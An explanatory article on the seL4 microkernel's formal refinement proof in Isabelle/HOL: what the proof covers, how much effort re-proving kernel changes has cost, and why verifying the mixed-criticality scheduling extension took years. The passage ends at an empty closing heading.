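# Maintaining and porting the seL4 refinement proof across kernel changes and processor architectures

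## What is the seL4 refinement proof, and what exactly does it cover?

seL4 is a small operating system kernel whose developers built it together with a mathematical proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented the result as the first proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The team wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant: people supply the argument, and the program checks every step. In Isabelle the word "sorry" marks a step that the author has assumed without proof, and the seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, still celebrates 29 July 2009, the day the last "sorry" disappeared. The kernel has since gone into military systems, autonomous aircraft and mass-produced electric cars, and its code has kept changing.

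### The kernel and its objects

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. It has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the minimum in privileged mode and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs in unprivileged "user mode". seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser 2026, *seL4*), while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

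The kernel is small, so a newcomer needs to know only a few of its objects to follow the proof. A thread is a running sequence of instructions, and the kernel keeps its priority, saved registers and current state in a thread control block. An address space is the memory a thread can access, defined by page tables that translate the addresses a program uses into physical ones. A capability is a token that identifies one object and grants certain rights over it. A program can act on an object only if it holds a suitable capability.

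seL4 is unusual in that it leaves the management of free memory to user programs. After start-up it hands that memory to the first user program as "untyped" regions. To create a thread, a program asks the kernel to retype part of such a region into a thread control block. The kernel keeps a tree of which capabilities derive from which, so that it can later withdraw them all and reuse the memory. Much of the difficulty of the proof lies in that tree.

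### Three descriptions and two steps

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, at the top, defines what each kernel operation does but not how. It uses sets, functions and trees, and where several results would be acceptable, it allows all of them. The design specification, one level below, adds the data structures and algorithms. For example, it represents the tree of capabilities as a doubly linked list. The published papers call it the "executable specification", and a tool generates it from a prototype kernel written in Haskell. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed and which another tool translates into Isabelle/HOL.

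Each step between neighbouring levels has its own proof in l4v, the public repository of seL4's specifications and proofs. seL4's *Design Spec Refinement Proof* shows that the design specification correctly implements the abstract one. The C proof shows that the C code implements the design specification. Refinement is transitive, so together the two proofs establish functional correctness, meaning that the C code implements the abstract specification. The Haskell program does not have to be trusted, because the proof is about the definitions generated from it.

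The 2009 scheduler shows what "implements" or "refines" means here. When the kernel must choose the next thread to run, the abstract specification permits any runnable thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The design specification narrows the choice by searching a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and switching to the first runnable thread, or to the idle thread if it finds none.

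Suppose threads A and B can both run, A has the higher priority, and thread C is waiting for a message. The abstract specification permits the scheduler to select A, B or the idle thread. The design specification selects A, which is permitted, so it refines the abstract specification here. If a faulty search returned thread C, the proof would fail because the abstract specification doesn't permit that choice. But a scheduler that always preferred B would also refine the abstract specification, which has no scheduling policy. The priority rule carries over to the C code only through the second refinement step, which requires the code to make the same choice as the design specification.

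To extend this comparison to the whole kernel, Klein and colleagues used a standard technique called forward simulation. Write σ for a state of the more abstract machine, s for a state of the more concrete one, and R for a relation that holds when the two states represent the same situation. For every operation the proof must establish the following:

*If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

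If the starting states match, every run of the concrete machine has a matching run of the abstract one. *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of the work, specifies that the relation R must be equality for whatever is visible from outside the kernel. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to the memory and registers they can access, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too.

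The refinement proof lets people reason about the abstract specification, which is simpler than the C code. If they prove that a condition P before an operation guarantees a condition Q after it in the specification, the same holds for the C code. Some security properties do not have this form and need further proofs. The refinement proof also shows that the C code never dereferences a null pointer or overruns a buffer, and that every kernel call finishes.

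### Invariants

Neither step would succeed if the kernel could start an operation from any state. For example, the scheduler's search works only if every entry in a queue points to a real thread control block. Such a condition is called an invariant, a property of the kernel state that holds before and after every kernel operation, though the code may break it briefly during the operation, such as while linking a new element into a list. The 2009 proof contained over 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as "no two objects overlap in memory". Others relate separate parts of the kernel, such as the requirement that if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

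Invariants also depend on one another, as memory reuse shows. Before the kernel retypes a region, it must establish that nothing still refers to an old object there. Searching all memory would take far too long, so the code only checks whether the untyped capability for the region has any children in the derivation tree. A simplified justification for this check follows.

1. Every live object, meaning one that contains references to other objects, has a capability to it somewhere in memory.
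2. Any capability to an object inside an untyped region is a descendant of that region's untyped capability.
3. If the untyped capability has no children, the region therefore contains no live objects.
4. References are symmetric: if one object refers to another, the second leads back to the first, directly or indirectly. An object that is not live, and has no capability to it, therefore has nothing pointing at it.

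The kernel must then preserve all these properties when it deletes the object and during every other operation, so invariants take a lot of work to prove. A proof that the scheduler's queues stay well formed has to cover code unrelated to scheduling, because a stray pointer write anywhere could corrupt them. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) estimates that around 80% of the properties in the design-level proof concern the preservation of invariants. The team proved about 80 invariants on the design specification in a form that carries over directly to the C data structures, and none on the C code itself, so the C step required almost no extra work on invariants.

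### One source text under one configuration

The seL4 refinement theorem applies to one specific C file. Before compilation, the C preprocessor produces this file by joining the source files and keeping or dropping passages according to the build options. Isabelle then reads the file. Changing a line that ends up in it produces a different program that has not yet been verified, so Isabelle must check the proof again. The proof may pass unchanged or need repair.

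A small change to the C code can break the proof, as the function that sets a thread's priority shows. In the 2009 version, if the thread is in a queue, the function removes it and, if the thread can run, adds it to the queue for the new priority. In every case, the function then writes the new priority into the thread control block. Without that last assignment, the code would still compile, but the C state would hold the old priority where the design specification has the new one, so R would not hold and the proof would fail.

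Build options have the same effect, even when the source is unchanged. In the seL4 forum post *Which code is verified?*, Anna explains that the proof applies with options such as DEBUG and PROFILING switched off. To test whether a piece of source is part of the proof's input, she suggests changing it and checking whether the preprocessed file changes. A function in that file can be unverified only if it has an explicit assumption in place of a proof or the running kernel never calls it. Isabelle enforces this by starting from the kernel's entry points and rejecting the proof if anything they call has neither a proof nor an assumption.

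Four terms need keeping apart here. An architecture is a processor family and mode, such as 64-bit RISC-V. A platform is a particular board or chip within an architecture, with its own memory map and devices. A feature is something the kernel can support, for instance floating-point arithmetic or hypervisor mode, in which it hosts virtual machines. A build option is a switch that includes or excludes code, often the code for a feature. A verified configuration fixes all of these at once, and seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the combinations for which proofs exist or are under way:

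| Configuration | Architecture | Platform | Floating point | Hypervisor mode | Functional correctness of the C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 32-bit Arm | Sabre Lite | no | no | proved |
| ARM (imx8mm) | 32-bit Arm | IMX8MM-EVK | yes | no | proved |
| ARM_HYP | 32-bit Arm | Tegra TK1, Odroid XU4 | no | yes | proved |
| AARCH64 | 64-bit Arm | Jetson TX2 | yes | yes | proved |
| RISCV64 | 64-bit RISC-V | HiFive | no | no | proved, fast path in progress |
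| X64 | x86-64 | standard PC | yes | no | proved, without fast path |
| ARM_MCS | 32-bit Arm | Sabre Lite | no | no | in progress |
| RISCV64_MCS | 64-bit RISC-V | HiFive | no | no | in progress |

The "fast path" is a hand-optimised shortcut for the most common messages between programs. MCS (mixed-criticality systems) is a version of the kernel that treats processor time as a resource it controls. The first refinement step is complete for both MCS configurations. The MCS files in the source tree already carry the suffix "verified", which can be misleading.

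The proof's coverage changes from release to release. seL4's list of caveats adds the zynqmp and Raspberry Pi 4 platforms for 64-bit Arm. The release of 31 March 2026 allowed verification builds to use KernelAllowSMCCalls, a build option concerning calls to Arm's secure firmware, for the first time (seL4, 2026). Andronick (2019) writes in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* that there is no such thing as "the seL4 proof", since there are several proofs about several instances of the kernel.

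In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, was 200,000 lines long, and took about 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. Proofs and specifications totaled 480,000 lines by 2014, and Heiser now puts the proof base at well over a million. The C code has grown by less than half over the same period. Most of the growth in the proofs therefore comes from covering more properties and more versions of the kernel, and all of this added work must be kept consistent with the code.

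### What the proof takes for granted

The largest restriction is that the proof covers only a kernel running on a single processor core, because code that runs on several cores at once is much harder to reason about. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other assumptions, which concern the layers below the C code. The hardware must work as modelled. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, must be correct. The processor's caches, including the one that stores address translations, must be handled correctly. Some 1,200 lines of start-up code must leave the kernel in a proper initial state. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The functional correctness proof also assumes that the compiler is correct, although a separate binary verification removes that assumption on some architectures.

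The kernel's own memory accesses go through virtual address translation, but the model of C treats memory as flat. The team proved conditions meant to justify this simplification, but Isabelle does not check that the list of conditions is complete, so the team could have missed one. An error in Isabelle itself is less likely because the part that checks proofs is small, and a separate checker can examine its output.

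### The record since 2009

Seventeen years of use give some evidence of how well these assumptions hold. The seL4 Foundation states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since the proof was finished. Trustworthy Systems counts 160 bugs found in the C code before then, about 18 per thousand lines. Testing and early use found 16 of them, and the verification phase found the other 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, and many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

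The Foundation acknowledges that the unverified multicore version and the unverified support for virtual machines on Intel processors had defects even after they had matured. For example, the release notes for seL4 13.0.0, of July 2024, describe a defect in multicore builds with hypervisor mode that let a user program with access to a certain virtual-processor object make the kernel follow a null pointer and crash. The proof rules out this kind of fault in verified code. Verified configurations have also had small defects in every class of code or assumption that the proof leaves out, including start-up code and assumptions about compilers and hardware.

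The Foundation is reporting on its own product, and its claim is narrower than "no bugs". It covers only functional correctness defects, which are departures from the specification, so it excludes behaviour that the specification permits but users did not want. Given the theorem, a clean record on such defects is expected. A single confirmed defect would have pointed to a mistake in the model of C, in an assumption or in Isabelle. Hundreds of tests on every code change and more than a decade of deployment have provided many opportunities to find such a mistake.

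## What must be re-proved when the kernel changes, and what has that cost?

The clean record of verified seL4 belongs to versions whose proofs the team repaired after each code change. The amount of repair depends less on the length of a change than on which of the three descriptions it alters and which invariants it affects. *seL4® verification* (McInerney, 2024), a talk on the state of the proofs, gives two examples of how the proofs have evolved. One is a faster scheduler that uses a bitmap, and the other is "bound notifications", which let a thread wait for a message and a signal at the same time. According to seL4's release notes, both arrived in version 2.0.0 with full proofs for 32-bit Arm. How far the repairs spread depends on whether the change is visible to programs, as bound notifications are and the bitmap is not.

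### A faster scheduler

seL4 has 256 priorities, so when only a low-priority thread can run, the 2009 scheduler's search inspects many empty queues first. The new scheduler keeps one bit for each priority and sets it when that priority's queue contains a thread. On a 32-bit processor the 256 bits fill eight words. One further word, the top level, has a bit for each of the eight and shows which of them contain a set bit. A processor can find the highest set bit in a word very quickly, so the kernel now reads two words instead of searching. Suppose the most urgent runnable thread has priority 200. Since 200 = 6 × 32 + 8, the kernel finds bit 6 in the top-level word, goes to word 6 and finds bit 8 there.

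The 2009 abstract specification needs no change, because it lets the scheduler choose any runnable thread and mentions neither queues nor bitmaps. The team later wrote a deterministic version, required by the confidentiality proof, that specifies which thread runs next. A bitmap search that finds the same thread as the old search also satisfies that version.

The design specification does change, since it gains the bitmap as new state. Adding a thread to a queue must now set the right bits, and removing the last thread must clear them. Because the bitmap duplicates information held in the queues, the team also needs new invariants: a bit is set exactly when its queue contains a thread, and a top-level bit is set exactly when its word contains a set bit. A bit left set after its queue emptied would make the scheduler try to run a thread that isn't there, and a bit left clear could keep a runnable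 thread from ever running. The proof must establish both invariants for every kernel operation. In 2014 Klein and colleagues had the bitmap running but unverified, and they expected the proof to be straightforward because the data structures are simple and the changes well localised.

In the C proof, the relation between the C state and the design state must now cover the bitmaps. In *Revert SELFOUR-242*, a change to the l4v repository (Kolanski, 2016), the relation has one condition for each level of the bitmap, requiring the C array to contain the same words as the bitmap in the design specification. The proofs about adding and removing threads must then show that the C code and the design specification make the same updates to their bitmaps.

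The proofs about the abstract specification need no changes. These include the abstract invariants and the proofs of integrity and confidentiality, which show that programs cannot alter or learn information without authorisation. Once the two refinement proofs work again, these results apply to the new C code. Klein and colleagues found something similar when they verified the fast path for messages, where most of the repair was to the C proof and little was to the design-level one.

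A later change to the same bitmap had wider effects. The first version of *SELFOUR-242* reversed the order of the eight words so that the words for the highest priorities would share a block of cache memory with the top-level word. This reordering, which moved the word for priority 200 from position 6 to position 1, affected only the layout. But the change also altered when the kernel switches straight to another thread without running the scheduler, and it relied on an implicit assumption that the current thread had the highest priority of any runnable thread. The team proved this version correct and merged it. Kolanski removed it in November 2016 because the proofs did not model fairness or other scheduling guarantees. The removal added 1,982 lines and deleted 2,500 across 30 files.

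By late November 2017 there was a redesigned version, in which the scheduler itself compares the candidate thread with the current thread and the bitmaps before deciding. According to Kolanski's entry in the *Commit Graph* (2017), a log of changes to l4v, the scheduler became more complicated, the team rewrote numerous proofs about it from scratch, and the kernel and verification groups went through many iterations. A refinement proof checks the code only against what the specification covers, so developers can have good reason to reject a change even when its proof succeeds.

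### A change to the interface

Programs on seL4 can exchange messages through an object called an endpoint, or set flags in a notification object, which is how a device driver learns of an interrupt. Before version 2.0.0, a thread could wait for only one of these at a time. Version 2.0.0 lets a program bind a notification object to a thread, one to one. If a signal arrives while the thread is waiting for a message, the kernel delivers the flags as a one-word message.

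This change alters what the kernel does for its users, so the work starts with the abstract specification. The specification needs operations to bind and unbind, a new reference in each thread and notification object, and new behaviour for sending signals and receiving messages. Signalling used to affect only the notification object and the threads waiting on it, but now it may also have to remove a thread from an unrelated endpoint's queue.

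The new references also affect the argument for safe memory reuse, which requires references to be symmetric. If a thread points to a notification object, the object must point back, and deleting either one must remove both references. The team had to extend this invariant and prove it again for all operations. They then had to add the new behaviour to the design specification and the C code as well, and repair both refinement proofs.

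The proofs above the refinement proofs also break, because they are about the abstract specification, which has changed. Kumar (2015), in *aep-binding*, a snapshot of the repository during this work, lists repairs to the proofs of access control and information flow, and to those for capDL, a simpler description of the system in terms of its capabilities alone. ("AEP" stands for asynchronous endpoint, the old name for a notification object.) After revising a single function, which interprets a request to bind, the team updated the abstract invariants, the access-control proof and the design-level refinement on 15 September. It updated the C refinement and the capDL proofs the next morning, and the information-flow proof within another hour or so. A separate proof relating seL4 to a simpler separation kernel still contained one "sorry".

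Another part of the *Commit Graph* (Kumar, Matichuk and Sewell, 2015) shows how the team repaired so many proofs. On 10 September Kumar merged the feature with the main line of development, aiming only to make the proofs load, with "sorry" in place of the missing steps of the information-flow proof. Matichuk and others then filled the gaps one lemma at a time. The dates span about two weeks but are a poor measure of the total effort, because the log's first entry, on 2 September, is a single patch that combines all the earlier work.

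Adding a new kind of capability has similar effects today. In July 2025 the team added one that lets a program send a software-generated interrupt, a signal between cores on Arm processors. *seL4-L4.verified/proof* (2025), a listing of the repository, lists updates for it to the access-control proofs, the information-flow proofs and three groups of capDL proofs. The information-flow proof for RISC-V also needed an update, although the capability exists only on Arm.

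### From local edits to broken invariants

In 2009, Klein and colleagues sorted changes by how they affect the proof. Local edits to low-level code that leave the visible behaviour unchanged always took little effort to re-verify, roughly in proportion to their size. New features that hardly interact with existing ones take moderately more effort, and large features that cut across the kernel take much more. Changes to how an existing feature works take the most effort for their size. Klein and colleagues based these classes on their experience during development and acknowledge that they cannot quantify the effort precisely. The table adds later figures from their 2014 account, some of which are based on a weekly record of each contributor's time.

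| Change | Extent | Proof work |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | about a day each to write | 2–3 days each |
| System call that batches a short sequence of existing calls | one day to design and write | under a week |
| Fast path for messages | a large optimisation of C code | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | small edits at almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
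| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Deterministic abstract specification | specification rewritten for the confidentiality proof | 18.5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The new scheduling method, "Benno scheduling", was a small change that affected the whole kernel. The older method left a thread in its queue when it blocked during a message exchange, because it might soon be able to run again. This saved time on average, but in the worst case the scheduler had to remove every blocked thread in the system from the queues before it found one to run. Under Benno scheduling, the queues contain only runnable threads. This condition is a new kernel-wide invariant, and the change also broke a few existing invariants.

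Reply capabilities are the clearest example of why the length of a change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. When a client calls a server and waits for an answer, the server needs permission to reply. After finishing the first version of the design-level proof, the team decided that the kernel should create this permission automatically. When a message arrives, the kernel creates a single-use capability in the receiving thread and deletes it after use.

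Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only in carefully restricted circumstances. Ordinary message passing now triggered both operations, which are safe only if many conditions hold beforehand, so the team had to prove those conditions for many new paths through the code. Where some of them did not hold, the team either wrote special-case proofs or weakened existing invariants. It then had to re-prove every altered invariant across the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that this work took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

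That percentage implies an original effort of about six person-years. The design-level proof eventually took eight, so the percentage presumably refers to the work done up to that point. Interrupts and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years, which the paper equates with 32% of the time previously spent on verification. Those features affected about ten times as much code as reply capabilities did but took at most twice the work. They needed many new invariants but only minor adjustments to the old ones.

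Fixing implementation bugs is a common reason to change code, but Klein and colleagues point out that the verified C code needs no such fixes because it already matches its specification. A fair account of maintenance effort would subtract the debugging that an unverified kernel needs, but none of these figures does so.

### What the original proof cost

These repair figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the first proof took. Published totals for that proof range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different components. The component figures here are from Klein and colleagues, who describe those for the original kernel and its proof as rough, conservative estimates.

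| Total in person-years | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 11 | the two refinement proofs: 8 for the design level, 3 for the C code |
| 11.5 | the same, plus writing the abstract specification and setting up the generated one |
| 20.5 | the same, plus 9 for general frameworks, proof libraries and tools |
| 22.7 | the same, plus 2.2 for designing and programming the kernel |
| about 25 | an older total for design, documentation, implementation and verification |

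The figure of 25 comes from Trustworthy Systems. Toby (2015), a team member writing on the seL4 mailing list, described it as the raw number people quoted around 2012 and recommended the 2014 paper instead. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) give a figure of about 12 in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, a paper on LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. They call it "non-recurring engineering", or one-off development cost, and it is probably the 11.5 rounded up. They present it alongside a cost of $350 per line of code, but that cost corresponds to the larger totals. Klein and colleagues calculated $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years, and at the same cost per person-year, 12 person-years would come to about $190 per line.

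The 11 person-years spent on the seL4-specific proof are the most useful baseline for maintenance, because repairs reuse the existing tools. Reply capabilities took about 9% of that effort and Benno scheduling about 7%. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years with the tools in place, so one badly placed change to an existing feature can take a sixth of the effort of a fresh verification.

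Invariants make up a large share of the design-level proof, which helps explain the differences between the classes of change. A local optimisation in C has little effect on the invariants, whereas reply capabilities affected them directly.

### Predicting the effort

The effort in each case became known only after the work was done, but anyone who funds a verification project wants an estimate beforehand. The seL4 repository records the growth of every proof, so researchers have searched it for patterns. Klein, Andronick and colleagues summarise three such studies in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The first found that the length of each kernel call's specification rises in proportion to the length of its C code. An industry method that estimates code size from a description of what users need, in this case the user manual, predicted it poorly.

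Mark Staples and colleagues then studied productivity by comparing the final size of six proofs and three specifications with the person-weeks each had taken. The relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.914 (1 would be a perfect fit). They also compared the effort people reported for 24 individual contributions with all the lines each person had changed along the way. This fit was also close, with an R² of 0.93, but the slope was significantly different. Final size leaves out work that people later replaced, so a rate derived from finished proofs cannot simply be applied to a series of edits.

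The size of the proof itself is harder to know in advance. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), looked for an early sign of it in 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. (A lemma is a proved statement that later proofs can use.) Four of their six projects were parts of the seL4 proofs, and the other two were the largest software verifications in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. For each lemma they counted the distinct definitions on which its statement depends, and the total number of lines needed to prove it. In every project the number of lines grew with roughly the square of the number of definitions:

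*P ≈ c × S²*

Here *S* is the size of the statement, *P* is the length of the proof, and *c* is a constant that differs widely between projects. If *c* is 0.02, a statement that depends on 500 definitions needs about 5,000 lines of proof, and one that depends on 1,000 needs about 20,000. The 2009 refinement proofs had about 165,000 lines, according to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist's retrospective on formal methods, and they took 11 person-years, or one person-year per 15,000 lines. At that rate, the smaller proof would take one person 4 months and the larger one 16. Adding 50 definitions to the smaller statement would make it 10% larger and its proof 21% longer, at 6,050 lines.

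A square law is plausible for a kernel because each operation must preserve each invariant, so doubling both quadruples the number of pairs to check. Heiser and colleagues use the result to argue for building systems from small modules. In the example above, two separate modules with 500 definitions each would need 10,000 lines in total, half as many as one module with 1,000 definitions. But this saving requires the modules to be independent, and the parts of a microkernel depend closely on one another.

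The evidence for the square law has several weaknesses. In most cases the correlation is much weaker unless the researchers exclude definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof, and they can identify those exactly only once the proof exists. Klein and colleagues answer that an experienced engineer could remove obviously irrelevant definitions beforehand. They also report a wider study by Blanchette and colleagues, which found a good fit in only about 50 of roughly 200 archived projects, although software verification projects were prominent among the best fits. The three studies also measure different things. The first counts the lines specifying a kernel call, while the square law concerns definitions in a lemma, so nobody can yet combine the results into a formula for estimating a budget from a specification.

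The studies concentrate on the initial development of proofs, which is their main limitation for maintenance. The formula estimates how much proof a statement of a given size needs, not how much of an existing proof will fail when the statement changes. Reply capabilities made the kernel only slightly larger, so the formula would not have predicted the person-year of repairs that followed. Estimating repairs requires knowing which invariants the change will break.

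### Does verification discourage change?

Verifying changes to seL4 has taken less effort than verifying the original kernel. Even the reply capabilities and the new address spaces took between a sixth and a third of the effort already spent, and local edits took days. This contradicts DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that program verification would never be practical because real programs keep changing. As Donaldson recounts, they saw "no reason to believe" that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original.

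Elphinstone and Heiser, two of the kernel's designers, made the more moderate claim in 2013 that verification discourages change. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the kernel's performance. In 2009 the fast path, still unverified, delivered a message in 224 processor cycles. Verification uncovered a few defects in rare cases, and the extra checks that fixed them raised the figure to 259. Later work brought the verified version down to 227, but the best unverified version reached 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the remaining optimisations, but many of these brought small gains on particular processors, which the team did not consider worth the effort of repairing the proof.

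The difficulty of verification also limited how quickly the kernel could respond to interrupts. An interrupt may arrive during a long kernel operation, and in 2014 the guaranteed upper limit on the delay was 481 microseconds. The team estimated that it could reduce this to about 60 microseconds if it gave up on verification. The reduction would have required making many complex operations interruptible partway through, and each new stopping point adds invariants, most of them hard to prove, so the team accepted the slower response. It also kept experimental changes in a separate branch and moved them into the main kernel only after talking to the people who would have to repair the proof.

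Re-verification discourages small changes much less. An optimisation that took a day to write took another two or three days to verify, and the proof sometimes made the programming easier. In one case, knowing the invariants allowed a patch of about 20 lines to be reduced to one. The scheduler bitmap was unverified in 2014 but fully verified by version 2.0.0, which also suggests that the need for proof delays such changes more than it prevents them.

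The runtime domain schedule of 2026 is a recent case in which the interface changed. seL4 can divide processor time among groups of threads called domains, each of which runs only in its own time slots. This prevents one domain from learning about another through the scheduler's decisions. The team had spent 1.8 person-months modifying the scheduler in this way for the original confidentiality proof. But that proof required the schedule to be compiled into the kernel and fixed while the system ran. Proofcraft, the company that now does much of the verification work, reports in its *News* (2026) that this requirement made information-flow protection hard to use in practice.

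Proofcraft proposed an interface through which a running system can load a new schedule. A system might use long time slots while its virtual machines start up, then change to short ones so that each domain responds quickly. The old assumption of a static schedule still holds within each phase. But the schedule, which was a constant in the proof, is now kernel state that a program can change, so the repairs extend from the abstract specification down to the C code and up to the information-flow proof.

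The feature was already verified when it appeared in *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026), released on 31 March. The release breaks compatibility, so anyone who used domains must replace the old schedule file with start-up code in a user program. Verification has therefore not prevented changes to the interface, even where a security proof depended on the old design. Proofcraft's announcement gives no figure for the effort involved.

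The history of this feature also offers some support for Elphinstone and Heiser. The team finished the original confidentiality proof in November 2012, and the restriction it imposed on schedules lasted more than thirteen years. The effort of changing the proof may explain the delay, but so could a lack of funding or user demand. The repository doesn't show the reason, because it has no record of changes that developers never attempted.

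## Why did the mixed-criticality extension take years to verify?

The mixed-criticality extension, MCS, replaces reply capabilities, changes how the kernel shares out processor time and adds about 15% more code. Adding reply capabilities had changed less than 5% of the kernel and took about a person-year to verify. McInerney calls MCS a "large, invasive change", in contrast to the scheduler bitmap and bound notifications. The developers had a working version by 2018, but Proofcraft did not complete the functional correctness proof until June 2026, and only for one architecture.

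### Time as a resource

A mixed-criticality system runs several components on one processor, some of which would do much more damage than others if they failed. *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drone. Its flight control runs ten times a second and has 2 milliseconds to finish each time. The network driver needs the processor more often and at short notice, so it gets the higher priority, even though a lost packet is harmless, unlike late flight control. In the original kernel, a driver stuck in a loop would therefore stop the flight control completely.

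MCS prevents this with a new kernel object, the scheduling context, which holds a budget and a period. A thread can run only if it has a scheduling context with budget left. With a budget of 3 milliseconds and a period of 10 milliseconds, the driver gets at most 30% of the processor, whatever its priority. Programs control scheduling contexts through capabilities, as they do memory, and they need another capability to set a budget.

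Threads often use their budgets in pieces. If the driver runs for 1 millisecond before a more urgent thread takes over, it still has 2 milliseconds left, but it must wait before it can use the first millisecond again. The kernel therefore divides the budget into refills, each with an amount of time and when the thread may start using it. A thread may use no more than its budget in any stretch of time one period long. Without this rule, the driver could run for 6 milliseconds in a row by using its 3 milliseconds at the end of one period and another 3 at the start of the next.

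Messages can also transfer processor time between threads. A server without its own scheduling context runs on its client's, so its work uses the client's processor time. If the server calls another such server, the scheduling context moves again, and this chain can be any length. The kernel must eventually return the scheduling context to its owner, so it records each link of the chain in a reply object. These objects also replace reply capabilities. A program now creates reply objects in advance and supplies one whenever it waits for a call.

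### What the extension does to the proof

McInerney lists several reasons why MCS was hard to verify. It added new kernel objects and many new functions, including system calls, and made many existing functions much longer. The proof also needed new invariants, and the changes affected existing ones.

The extension added about 2,000 lines of code in the 2018 version, but its changes to existing behaviour matter more for the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 MCS pre-release (9.0.0-mcs)* describes new calls that send on one capability and wait on another in a single kernel entry. The release also removes the old reply calls, and waiting threads now receive messages in priority order instead of first come, first served. Programs can observe all of these changes, so the proof repairs start at the abstract specification.

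The budget check affects nearly every system call. On each entry, except on the fast path for messages, the kernel reads the clock and calculates how much time the current thread has used. If too little budget remains to complete the operation, the kernel acts as though the timer had already gone off. It moves the thread to a new release queue, which holds threads that could run if they had budget. A proof about a system call must also cover the case in which the kernel postpones the call.

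The new objects also bring new references. A scheduling context can belong to one thread or one notification object, and each of those can have at most one scheduling context. As with bound notifications, the links must match in both directions. Every reply object adds three pointers, one to a thread and two to its neighbours in the chain. The kernel must keep these pointers consistent even when a program deletes an object from the middle of the chain.

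### The loop that merges refills

MCS also requires every thread in a scheduling queue to have enough budget to exit the kernel. The timer cannot interrupt most kernel operations, so a thread that enters with too little time would overrun its budget. The requirement is based on the kernel's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take to handle one entry.

Lyons and colleagues set the minimum at twice the WCET but do not derive the factor of two. It may allow for one worst-case pass to leave the kernel and another for the thread's next call. They do explain why the kernel should enforce a minimum before a thread wakes. A thread that runs out of time may have to trigger a message to a handler, and the minimum avoids this on many of the kernel's wake-up paths.

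A thread draws on its first refill, the head refill, so that refill must meet the minimum. Interruptions break the budget into small pieces, which can leave the head refill too small. The kernel then merges refills until the head is large enough. Suppose the WCET is 10 microseconds, so the minimum is 20, and a budget of 100 microseconds consists of refills of 8, 7, 30 and 55.

1. The head refill holds 8 microseconds, which is less than 20, so the kernel merges it with the next one.
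2. The new head holds 15 microseconds, which is still too little, so the kernel merges again.
3. The head now holds 45 microseconds. The loop stops, leaving refills of 45 and 55.

Merging delays the use of small amounts but doesn't discard them. The total is still 100 microseconds.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the loop always stops properly. Suppose the whole budget were 12 microseconds, in refills of 8 and 4. One merge would produce a single refill of 12, still below the minimum, with nothing left to merge. Functional correctness includes proving that every kernel call finishes, so the team had to rule this case out.

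McInerney's solution is a new system-wide invariant, that a scheduling context must have a budget of at least twice the WCET. Write *W* for the WCET, *C* for the budget and *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ for the refills. The argument is then short:

*If r₁ + … + rₙ = C and C ≥ 2W, the head refill reaches 2W after at most n − 1 merges.*

After *n* − 1 merges only one refill remains, and it holds the whole budget. This argument depends on the refills adding up to the budget, and merging does not change their total. McInerney also asks whether the additions could overflow, meaning that a sum becomes too large for its machine word and wraps round to a small number. Because the refills add up to the budget *C*, no partial sum can exceed *C*, so the additions cannot overflow if *C* fits in a machine word.

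The invariant must hold for all scheduling contexts at all times, because any of them may reach the loop later. The operation that sets a budget must therefore reject values that are too small. A new scheduling context has a budget of zero, so the condition can apply only after a program has configured the context.

### A ring buffer and a list

The specification and the C code also store refills differently. The specification uses a list, and removing the first refill shortens it. The C code uses an array inside the scheduling context and treats it as a ring buffer, where the last slot is followed by the first. Removing the first refill moves the starting position forward one slot and leaves the old data in the array.

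The smallest scheduling context has room for eight refills on a 64-bit processor, in slots 0 to 7. If four refills start at slot 6, they occupy slots 6, 7, 0 and 1. For a list of *n* refills, an array of *m* slots and a starting position *h*, the two forms match when *n* ≤ *m* and:

*element i of the list = slot (h + i) mod m, for every i from 0 to n − 1*

The proof must show that every operation on the buffer, including those that wrap round the end of the array, has the same effect as the corresponding operation on the list. The relation between the buffer and the list must ignore old data in unused slots. The number of slots also varies, because programs choose the size of each scheduling context. The team had to handle all of this in the merging loop, along with termination and overflow, since each merge changes the buffer's contents and starting position.

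### From 2018 to 2026

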